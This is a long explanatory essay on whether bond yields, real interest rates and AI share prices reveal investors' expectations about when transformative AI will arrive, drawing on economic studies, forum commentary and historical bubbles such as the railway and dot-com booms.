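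According to Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a newer version from June 2026 again finds that real rates rise with both expected and realised growth across countries. They note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues reasonably explain part of this conflict. Over a year or two, a central bank that sets rates high slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. Over decades, they argue, that effect fades and expected growth drives the rate.

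There is less evidence that expecting to die makes people save less. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the mechanism for individuals, but there is little evidence on a danger to everyone at once. The post says that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, while the paper reports both surveys in which they saved more and a comparison of 19 countries in which greater fear went with less saving.

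### Whether traders would correct a rate that was too low

If AGI is near and long-term interest rates don't reflect it, traders should be able to profit by betting that rates will rise. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, so a trader who expects higher rates can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back later for less. The post estimates that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, and that $1 trillion or more is at stake in US government bonds alone.

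But the trade is worth making only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Suppose a trader is right that AGI will arrive in 2032, and everyone else realises it the day before. She would have waited years for a profit that she either won't live to spend or will hardly need. Nobody who shared her view would want to buy her position in any earlier month either. Traders who expect AGI to arrive abruptly therefore have little reason to make the trade, even if they are certain it will arrive.

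Something similar can happen when beliefs spread slowly. One commenter on the post imagines that a small group of investors accepts the argument and bets on higher rates, but nobody else follows for years. Anyone thinking of joining them has to worry about being the last to join, which can keep the trade from ever starting. The commenter also doubts that a fortune would tempt people much if they had only three years of normal life left to enjoy it.

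Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that the trade fails in this way only if AI takes over almost overnight and investors never see it coming, a combination they consider unlikely. They add that someone who expects AGI soon can borrow cheaply now and spend or donate the money, which is worth doing even if rates never rise. This is sensible for the borrower but does little to correct the rate, because even a billionaire can't spend enough to noticeably reduce the world's supply of savings. To correct it, millions of people would have to save less, or investors with a lot of capital would have to make the trade.

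The objection is therefore strongest if AGI arrives suddenly in the next few years. If AI improves gradually and in public, a trader can expect other people to revise their views before AGI arrives, and she can sell while the profit is still useful. Even then, she might prefer to buy AI shares, which seem a more direct bet on the same belief, and her opinion would then affect share prices more than bond yields.

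Another commenter makes a simpler objection, that hardly anyone who trades bonds has thought about the question. Prices combine traders' judgements, and this commenter doubts that trading firms have any estimate of the probability of transformative AI. If a few traders do, the commenter argues, they control too little money to affect the rate. Others reply that the arguments for AGI are public and that traders have a strong incentive to look for important risks others have missed. When someone points out that people at the trading firm Jane Street read about AI risk, another commenter answers that the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. A more moderate view is that many investors may have an estimate for the next five or ten years, but almost none have one for thirty years ahead.

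The reply about incentives is convincing only if the trade is profitable, so it depends on the answer to the previous objection. There is some evidence that bond investors do react to AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of major models, whereas the simple argument predicts a rise.

The commenters also disagree about how well investors anticipated the Covid-19 pandemic. One remembers discussing what to stock up on with housemates on 6 February 2020, two weeks before share prices began to crash. Another replies that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. If investors were slow, it was by a few weeks, which would hardly matter to someone forecasting AGI. But investors might take much longer to agree about AGI than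 about a pandemic, which quickly produces case counts that anyone can check.

How far low rates should move a forecast depends mostly on whether investors would notice that AGI was close and act on it. For example, a forecaster might give AGI within ten years a 25% chance. She thinks investors would have a 30% chance of already having pushed rates up visibly if AGI is coming by then, and a 5% chance of having done so by mistake if it isn't. If rates haven't risen, the likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, and her forecast falls to about 20%. If she used 80% instead of 30%, it would fall to about 7%. The objections about traders make the smaller update more reasonable.

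### Why rates might stay low even if investors expect AGI

The real rate could also stay low even if investors expect AGI and trade on it. The simple argument assumes that richer people value an extra dollar much less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the goods people already buy, or new goods. Chow and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. If AI leads to treatments for ageing, for example, people might want money in 2050 as much as they do today, and so they would keep saving. The same could happen if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, since growth that makes everybody richer doesn't change that comparison. In both cases, extinction risk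 would still raise the rate.

Who owns the AI could matter even more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over work and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build wealth beforehand. Capital then brings a claim on future AI labour as well as its ordinary return, so people will pay higher interest to borrow money to buy it. When shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16% before the technology exists, compared with about 3% without the competition.

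A second paper by the same economist reaches nearly the opposite result. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens in the model because AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. The people whose saving sets the safe rate may own few shares and expect AI to make their labour less valuable. They save more even though the economy is getting richer, and their demand for safe bonds pushes the rate down.

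Chow and colleagues considered inequality in their original post and thought it would only weaken the effect. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would still have the most influence on prices. They also doubted that growth of 30% a year could happen without benefiting most people. This second argument is weaker against Maresca's model, where growth reaches only 11%.

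The disagreement is about how easily people can trade. If the future owners of AI could borrow freely against their gains, they would borrow from worried workers until both groups were content with the same interest rate, and the owners' optimism would help push that rate up. If the owners can't borrow freely, or if workers can't insure against losing their income, the workers' fear can keep the safe rate low. Real financial markets have both problems to some degree, so the simple model probably overstates how much rates would rise, though it is unclear by how much. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

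Other economists describe further ways that AI could affect interest rates. If wealthy people save most of what they gain from AI, the extra savings would lower rates. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, so that lenders accept a lower yield. But firms that expect AI to be productive will want to borrow and build, which raises rates. Andrews and Farboodi review these possibilities and conclude that they can't tell from their data which is right. This weakens the inference from low rates in particular, because if expected AGI hardly moves yields, the likelihood ratio for low rates is close to 1.

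### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since the original post. The German-language article *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports US real rates of 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty on 23 November 2026. The 30-year rate was about double its level at the end of 2022. Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* (2026), a series that runs to June 2026, gives an average of only 1.14% and a low of −0.44% in November 2021. The ten-year rate had reached 2.91% by 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

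If AI explained the whole increase of about 1.6 points in the 30-year rate, the rule of thumb from the post's model would imply that investors now see roughly a 1.6% chance of transformative AI each year, or nearly 40% over thirty years. Few analysts explain the increase that way. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise in 2026 mostly to an inflation shock. US prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), and the Federal Reserve has raised interest rates in response. In late November investors put the chance of another rate increase in December at about 95%.

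*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February came from the real rate, which already subtracts the inflation that investors expect. Higher inflation alone needn't raise the real rate, but a central bank that fights inflation does raise it for as long as investors expect policy to stay tight. Investors also want extra compensation for tying up their money for decades. Chow and colleagues explained the two-point rise during 2022 in much the same way, by high inflation, tighter monetary policy and the war in Ukraine. Treating a similar rise in 2026 as a sign of AGI would be inconsistent without further evidence.

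The pattern across maturities also fits the central bank explanation. Between July and 23 November, the ten-year real rate rose from about 2.4% to 2.8%, while the 30-year rate rose only from 3.05% to 3.19%, so most of the increase was in what investors earn over the next ten years. A growing belief that AGI will arrive before 2036 could produce the same pattern, so AI may have contributed, but the pattern can be explained without it.

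Measurements of the real rate are noisy. Between 6 and 16 November, the ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That ten-day rise is more than half the change that the post's model predicts for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Some of the recent rise may reflect selling of inflation-linked bonds in particular. At an auction on 19 November, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields implied average inflation of only 2.15% over the next ten years. *US-Anleihen* reports that David Enna, who writes Tipswatch, called that highly unlikely as a forecast and thought it reflected that week's market turmoil. If he is right, the inflation-linked yield overstates the true real rate.

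Long-term rates have also been this high before. The 30-year real rate peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). Hopes of faster growth during the dot-com boom may have contributed, but a recession and slower growth followed. A 30-year rate of 3.2% is therefore quite likely whether or not investors expect AGI, so the rise since 2022 is little reason to shorten a timeline.

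The ten-year rate supports a firmer conclusion. In the simple example above, a 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years would put that rate at 7.7%, almost five percentage points above its 2 December level. Unless an effect like the one in Maresca's second model is holding the rate down, bond investors as a group don't expect AI to transform the economy by the early 2030s.

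## How bond yields moved when new models were released

Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields changed in the weeks around the release of new AI models, which avoids some of the problems with interpreting the level of interest rates. If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about what the models can do should move long-term bond prices.

The study uses government bonds because their payments are fixed. Their price can change only if investors value future money differently or doubt that the government will pay in full. Nvidia's share price, by contrast, may rise simply because investors expect the company to sell more chips.

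### How the study works

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new model. The dates run from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers.

Andrews and Farboodi follow yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They start early because news about a model often gets out before its release. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week in advance. The researchers use a regression to estimate the typical change in yields on each day of the window, then add up the daily changes to get the total. They repeat this with a window of 15 days on either side.

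Yields move constantly, so they would change somewhat around any 30 dates. The permutation test draws random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If few of the random sets produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But this test doesn't account for the possibility that one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test does, because it keeps the real dates and their spacing, and shifts the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs a long run of data after the last release, so it excludes models released after 7 July 2025.

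Andrews and Farboodi judge whether a release was good or bad news about AI progress by using a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, the system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

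### What happened to yields

Long-term Treasury yields fell around new model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

The table gives p-values for these changes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values for the number of bonds they tested.

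| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields moved is fairly strong for releases around which the forecast date for AGI became earlier, at least over the shorter window. Around the other releases, yields did not clearly rise or fall.

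A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases twice, by how far the AGI forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For 20-year Treasuries, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 over the shorter window, where 1 would mean an identical order. Over the longer window it was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

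Oddly, yields didn't rise around the releases when the AGI forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. However, almost all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability stayed above 95% from autumn 2023.

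### What the fall would mean in a simple model

Yields fell most clearly when the news suggested faster AI progress, but the standard theory of interest rates predicts a rise.

Andrews and Farboodi first work out what the fall in yields would mean if the standard theory were right. In the formula from the previous section, r = ρ + γg + x, a lower rate can come from lower expected growth, g, or a lower yearly probability of an extreme outcome, x. The term x covers both extinction and an economy so rich that nobody needs savings, because a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case.

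They estimate that the average release lowered real rates for the period more than ten years ahead by about 0.098 percentage points. If the whole change was in x, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If it was all in growth, and γ is 2, they lowered their estimate of yearly growth by 0.049 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, but the data show almost no such pattern.

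These figures depend on strong assumptions. Andrews and Farboodi treat all investors as a single person, which would be accurate only if people could insure themselves against every risk, including losing their income to AI. They also assume that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to when an extreme outcome might happen. They call some of their assumptions implausible.

The totals are also hard to believe. Over 30 releases, investors would have cut expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Unless their estimates rose again between releases, that probability must have been at least 2.93% a year in late 2022. The 30-year real rate was then about 1.6%, so the combined contribution of impatience and ordinary growth to that rate would have had to be negative.

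Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities around the releases that brought the AGI forecast forward. This doesn't fit with investors having moved their expected date for AGI from the late 2030s to the late 2020s. That shift could have lowered rates for the later period, but it would have raised yields on shorter bonds.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

"Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", by Andrews and Farboodi, reports that bond yields fell around the release of new models. A version that appeared in September 2025 covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. In its abstract, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls as lower expected growth or a lower probability of extreme outcomes. Early readers could easily take this to mean that investors did not believe in transformative AI, and Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with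 "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, partly because other economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI could lower yields.

Maresca's second model, in which the gains from AI go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, is one of these. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a glut of savings that could lower rates even if workers gain. As AI takes over tasks, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it as they get richer. In his model the long-run interest rate is

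R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake, and ρ is impatience, as before. If ρ is 4%, for example, the rate is 2% when θW equals 1 and 1% when it equals 3.

However, the rate in Caballero's model is lower only once the economy has built a large stock of AI capital. During the boom that builds this stock, demand for investment pushes the rate up. Investors who expect lower rates after the boom might accept lower yields on 30-year bonds today, but this wouldn't explain why short-term yields also fell.

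Andrews and Farboodi describe a more immediate version, in which good news makes investors richer now and they buy more safe assets. If so, share prices should rise around releases, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than around random dates. This also counts somewhat against the explanation based on unequal ownership. The evidence isn't decisive, because share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest gain and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private at the time.

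The remaining explanation is that AI makes US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official budget estimates for a decade in which productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. Tax revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, leaving the government with more money to pay its creditors. They calculate that with an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, US debt would reach about 124% of GDP by 2055, instead of 172%.

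This explanation requires only a small change in beliefs. Kung and colleagues give two figures for how far yields would fall if growth rose by 0.1 percentage points, about 0.7 and 1.0 points. On either figure, investors would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points to lower yields by 0.1 points. Investors also no longer treat Treasuries as perfectly safe, which supports Kung and colleagues' case. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes how the extra price investors pay for that safety has eroded.

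But if investors thought default had become less likely, the cost of insuring against it should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi checked credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the government defaults, and found little change around releases. These contracts cover only five years, so the perceived risk of a later default may have changed, but five-year Treasury yields fell as well. A lower perceived risk of default therefore probably explains only part of the fall in yields.

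### Open-weight and closed-weight models

Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates come from companies that mostly don't release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds models whose weights anyone can download, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. It covers 24 closed-weight and 23 open-weight models, using the window of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

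Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The effect across all models was close to zero. The difference between the two groups held up in most checks, but in some the rise around open releases was not clearly distinguishable from the general trend in yields.

Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted in similar ways around the release of both. If yields responded only to how soon investors expected AGI, they should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release. Investors may instead be responding to who profits. More of the gains from a closed model go to its owner, which fits the explanations based on unequal wealth, while an open model may lead many more firms to borrow and invest. The safer-debt explanation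 fits less well, since growth from either kind of model would raise tax revenue.

The two kinds of release may also have happened to coincide with different economic news. Björkegren's results conflict with the main study on another point. When he divided his releases by whether the AGI forecast moved earlier or later, he found no meaningful difference in yields. When Andrews and Farboodi add models from Meta and DeepSeek, they still find a larger fall in yields around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but the statistical evidence is weaker. The link between yields and AGI forecasts is therefore less certain than the fall in yields around closed releases.

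### How far the data can be trusted

Thirty releases is a small sample, so a single unusual month could have a large effect. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi left out each release in turn, and the results stayed similar. When they left out two or three at a time, yields still fell around the releases that brought the AGI forecast forward, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

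Overlap between the windows is a more serious problem. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and each window lasts 61 trading days, so the average trading day that year falls in more than three windows. The regression can separate the effects of the releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this is imperfect, since a disappointing model and a breakthrough presumably affect investors differently.

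They handle other news more thoroughly. Their results for long-term bonds changed little when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. They also drew their random dates only from days with other important events, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-term yields around the releases that brought the AGI forecast forward was still unusually large.

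A narrower window gives a smaller effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, add up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over three-day windows around AI releases. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. All four estimates fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Björkegren calculates that an earlier version of the main study implied a total fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term yields from the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone. The two measures differ, because the natural rate excludes the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. But much of the movement in the longer windows seems to happen on days when it is harder to separate the effect of AI from other influences.

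The natural rate has risen by about one point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch find that AI releases can't explain the rise. AI may still be raising yields through borrowing. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how companies that borrow to build data centres add to the supply of long-term debt, which competes with Treasuries for investors' money. Long-term Treasury yields were at multiyear highs by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). AI could therefore lower yields in the weeks around a release and raise them over the year.

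### What a forecaster can learn from the reaction

The study is some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, which weakens one objection to drawing conclusions from low interest rates. But it doesn't make low rates stronger evidence against AGI, because investors may accept lower yields when they expect more from AI.

For the same reason, economists can't infer a date for AGI from the reaction. Yields could fall by 0.1 points because investors expect AGI in 2032 and worry about their wages, or because they found the new model disappointing. Until economists can tell these cases apart, the likelihood ratio for AGI by any particular year is close to 1.

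A forecaster should also be careful about treating this evidence as independent of benchmarks. Investors were reacting to many of the same models that benchmarks measure, and Andrews and Farboodi used changes in AGI forecasts to separate good news from bad. Someone who has already updated on GPT-5's test scores shouldn't shorten her timeline again because yields fell around its release.

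## Share prices, investor sentiment and bubbles

Shares in AI companies seem a more direct guide to AGI timelines than government bonds, because their prices depend on how much money investors expect AI to make. Changes in share prices also attract far more attention. Shares in chip makers lost more than a quarter of their value between early October and mid-November 2026, and a forecaster might reasonably ask whether investors had stopped believing that AGI was near.

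Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who made the case for using interest rates, call the attempt to extract expectations about AI from share prices "simply futile" in an appendix to their 2023 post.

### Why share prices are hard to interpret

Their main reason is that shares pay off only if AI goes well. A growing belief that AGI is near could therefore raise AI share prices, if investors expect higher profits, or lower them, if investors see a higher risk of extinction.

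Even if AI goes well, its developers may not keep the profits. OpenAI still capped its investors' returns when Chow and colleagues were writing, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. They also think it very plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company that had built transformative AI and to spread the gains more widely.

It is also unclear which shares to look at. Even if investors in 2023 had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would have included it, because it was private. This problem matters less since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

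One reader replied that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI should have made such a belief visible even then. Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion and, according to rumours, could receive at most $105 billion in return. Microsoft's market value was about ten times its annual revenue, so the reader calculated that the deal could add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to that value. Another reader pointed out that the multiple applies to a single year's revenue, so the gain would be only about 6% if the money arrived over ten years. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% when it announced the investment, a normal daily movement, though investors had probably expected the deal.

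The last reason is that AGI could lower share prices by raising the interest rate, r, at which investors discount future dividends. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, the price of a share is

price = yearly dividend ÷ (r − g)

Combining this with the earlier formula for the interest rate, r = ρ + γg, shows which effect is larger. Suppose that impatience, ρ, is 1% and γ is 2. With growth of 2%, the interest rate is 5%, and a share costs about 33 times its yearly dividend. If growth rises permanently to 5%, the interest rate rises to 11%, and the share costs only about 17 times its dividend. Faster growth has halved its price. If γ were 1, the two effects would cancel, and below 1 faster growth would raise share prices. Economists disagree about the right value. (The appendix expresses this condition through the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ here,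 but seems to have it the wrong way round.)

### Comparing AI shares with other shares

A higher interest rate affects all companies, so several readers suggested comparing AI shares with the rest of the market. In the example above, the higher rate halves the price of an ordinary share. If an AI company's profits also triple relative to everyone else's, its share price rises by half, and the ratio between the two prices triples. The comparison removes most of the effect of interest rates, although higher rates lower AI share prices more because much of the companies' expected profit is far in the future. It can't detect fear of extinction, because that would lower both prices by about the same proportion.

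One commenter recommends chip makers in particular, because most of them are public, private rivals can't easily displace them, and they have usually gained when people expected more demand for computer hardware. The commenter had suggested this less than a year earlier, and Nvidia's shares had since risen by about 161%, nearly matching the 162% that Chow and colleagues had calculated for a long-term bet on rising interest rates. It was an excellent investment tip but is less useful as evidence about AGI, because demand for chips would also grow if AI became a large and useful industry without ever doing most valuable work.

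The level of a share price is hard to use for a similar reason. One reader replied to Chow and colleagues on the forum LessWrong that Nvidia was then worth $400 billion, but that nobody could tell how much of this came from an expected AI boom. There is no market in which investors price Nvidia as if AGI will never arrive, so there is no such price to compare with the actual one.

Another LessWrong reader gives a reason to trust share prices more than interest rates. Professional traders earn money by working out which shares will do better than others, whereas hardly anyone pays them to estimate the chance of the world ending soon. This is a good argument for paying attention to relative share prices, but it only means that traders try to estimate each company's profits correctly, and those profits may have little to do with the date of AGI.

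Some people may also buy AI shares for reasons other than expected return. One commenter argues that donors who worry about AI should own AI shares even if the shares are fairly priced, because money would be most useful to these donors if AI progressed quickly. If enough donors did this, AI share prices would rise without anyone changing their forecast.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release

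Good news about AI capability can lower the price of the shares that a forecaster would be most likely to watch. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

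A strong model that costs little to train is, if anything, a reason to expect AGI sooner, because every laboratory can do more with the chips it has. Investors sold Nvidia shares because they feared that laboratories would need fewer chips. Apple and Meta, which could benefit from cheap AI, rose on the same day. Comparing chip makers with the rest of the market would have made a forecast worse in this case, because a forecaster who lengthened her timeline when chip shares fell behind would have updated in the wrong direction.

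The timing of the fall in Nvidia's shares fits poorly with the efficient market hypothesis, because R1 had been public for a week and DeepSeek had published its cost estimate a month earlier. Investors may have needed that time to understand the implications, or many may have noticed only when DeepSeek's app became popular. They may also have been wrong about Nvidia, because cheaper AI can increase total demand for chips if people use much more of it. Nvidia's shares had reached a new record by the end of June 2025.

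Chip shares fell again in July 2026. Twin Cities News Talk's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026) lists Chinese competition among the causes, along with worries about AI spending and high valuations. Chinese competition could be good for AI capability, while the other two causes are mostly financial. A forecaster could not have distinguished these causes from the size of the fall alone.

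### How a bubble can last

A bubble occurs when asset prices rise above what the assets' expected future income justifies. Nobody can observe expected income directly, so bubbles are hard to identify while they are happening, and economists often disagree afterwards about whether there was one. If the efficient market hypothesis is true, bubbles should be small and short, because informed traders would bet against overpriced shares.

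Arbitrage is trading that profits from a wrong price and thereby corrects it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why it often fails. The people who know enough to do it mostly invest other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell whether a loss came from bad luck or bad judgement, so they judge funds by past results and withdraw money from those that have lost it.

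Their model describes an asset that costs too little. Its price is its true value, minus the pessimism of uninformed traders, plus the money that informed funds invest in it. Suppose that the true value is 100, pessimism takes off 30, and the funds invest all of their 20. The price is then 90. Next, the uninformed traders become more pessimistic, and the 30 becomes 40. If the funds still had 20 to invest, the price would drop to 80. But the funds lose money as the price falls. If their clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost, the funds end up with only 12, and the price falls to 72. (The numbers are invented, but the equations are the ones in the paper.)

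The funds therefore have the least money to invest when the asset is cheapest. Shleifer and Vishny add that fund managers know this could happen, so they invest less from the start.

During a bubble, a fund that thinks AI shares are overpriced can bet against them by selling borrowed shares. If the price doubles before it buys them back, the fund loses as much as it sold them for. Its clients may then withdraw their money, forcing it to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further. A trader who is certain that a bubble will burst can therefore still lose everything by betting against it too early.

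Investors can sometimes get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, a study of overvalued companies, describes investors with little money who spent heavily on identifying such companies and then revealed their findings. Shareholders sold, the price fell, and the investors profited. This works well when someone can prove that a company is overvalued, for example by showing that its sales figures are false. Nobody can publish comparable proof that AGI is twenty years away, so an error in investors' AGI forecasts could last much longer.

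Prices can also mislead because investors copy each other. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models in which sensible people ignore what they know and follow those who chose before them. Suppose that investors decide one after another whether to back a technology. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier investors did but not why. If the first two both invest, the third should invest even if her own hint is negative, because two positive hints outweigh it. The same is true for everyone after her. In this example, the group has a one in five chance of settling on the wrong choice, however many investors there are. If they had shared their hints, a large group would almost certainly have been right.

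The example assumes that investing always costs the same. Share prices rise as people buy, so at some point an investor with a negative hint will find the shares too expensive and sell. That makes pure copying less likely in the stock market than in decisions without a market price, such as whether to build a data centre. Copying can still happen if investors are unsure how much the earlier buyers knew. Either way, the fiftieth investor to buy AI shares adds much less evidence about AI than the first.

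### Why prices can fall while a technology succeeds

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) show in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that prices can rise and crash around a successful new technology even if every investor is rational. They attribute this to changes in the risk as the technology spreads.

At first, only a few small firms use the technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. This uncertainty makes the firms more valuable, because growth compounds. A firm that grows at 10% a year for twenty years becomes about 7 times as large. A firm with an equal chance of growing at 0% or 20% a year becomes about 20 times as large on average. Investors don't demand much extra return for the risk, because they can own a little of many such firms and the technology's failure would barely affect the rest of the economy.

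If the technology turns out to be productive, expected profits rise and so do share prices. But it also becomes more likely that the whole economy will adopt it. A disappointment would then make everyone poorer, and investors can't avoid that risk by owning many firms. They therefore demand a higher return, so they will pay less for the shares today. Eventually this outweighs the rise in expected profits, and share prices fall.

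Pástor and Veronesi simulated their model 50,000 times, and the economy adopted the technology in about 2% of the runs. In those runs, the price of the new firms' shares relative to their capital typically rose and then fell for about five years, though in 5% of them the fall took less than 1.7 years. Investors in the model never expect a fall. The average shows one because historians look back at the technologies that succeeded, and in those cases the risk to the whole economy always rose.

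The model predicts that prices reach their lowest point when adoption becomes certain, and that the new firms' shares become more volatile and more sensitive to the overall market. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fits this well. Between 1997 and 2002 its volatility tripled and its sensitivity to the market doubled. Prices reached their low in 2002, and American productivity growth accelerated afterwards. American railway shares showed a similar pattern before 1857, soon after the railways had begun to expand west of the Mississippi.

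These tests are less convincing than they look. Pástor and Veronesi infer from the model that internet adoption became certain in 2002, but about half of American adults were already online in 2000, so there was probably little doubt left by then. The financial panic of 1857 could explain falling prices and high volatility without any change in expectations about railways. An ordinary bubble would also produce much of the same evidence, since shares in a bursting bubble become volatile and fall more than the rest of the market.

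The paper is most useful to AGI forecasters as a warning that they could update in the wrong direction after a crash. If the model is right, AI shares could crash because investors have become more confident that AI will transform the economy.

### Railways, telecoms and the internet

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. In 1846 alone, Parliament approved more than 4,500 miles of new line. Companies never built much of what Parliament approved during the boom, and thousands of investors lost their money. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and most of that growth came after the shares had started to fall.

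In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent about $500 billion on their networks, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. By 2001 only a few percent of the optical fibre in America was in use, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, but the fibre now carries internet traffic. The article concludes that investors in booms like this one were right about the technology but wrong about the timing, because they overestimated how fast demand would grow.

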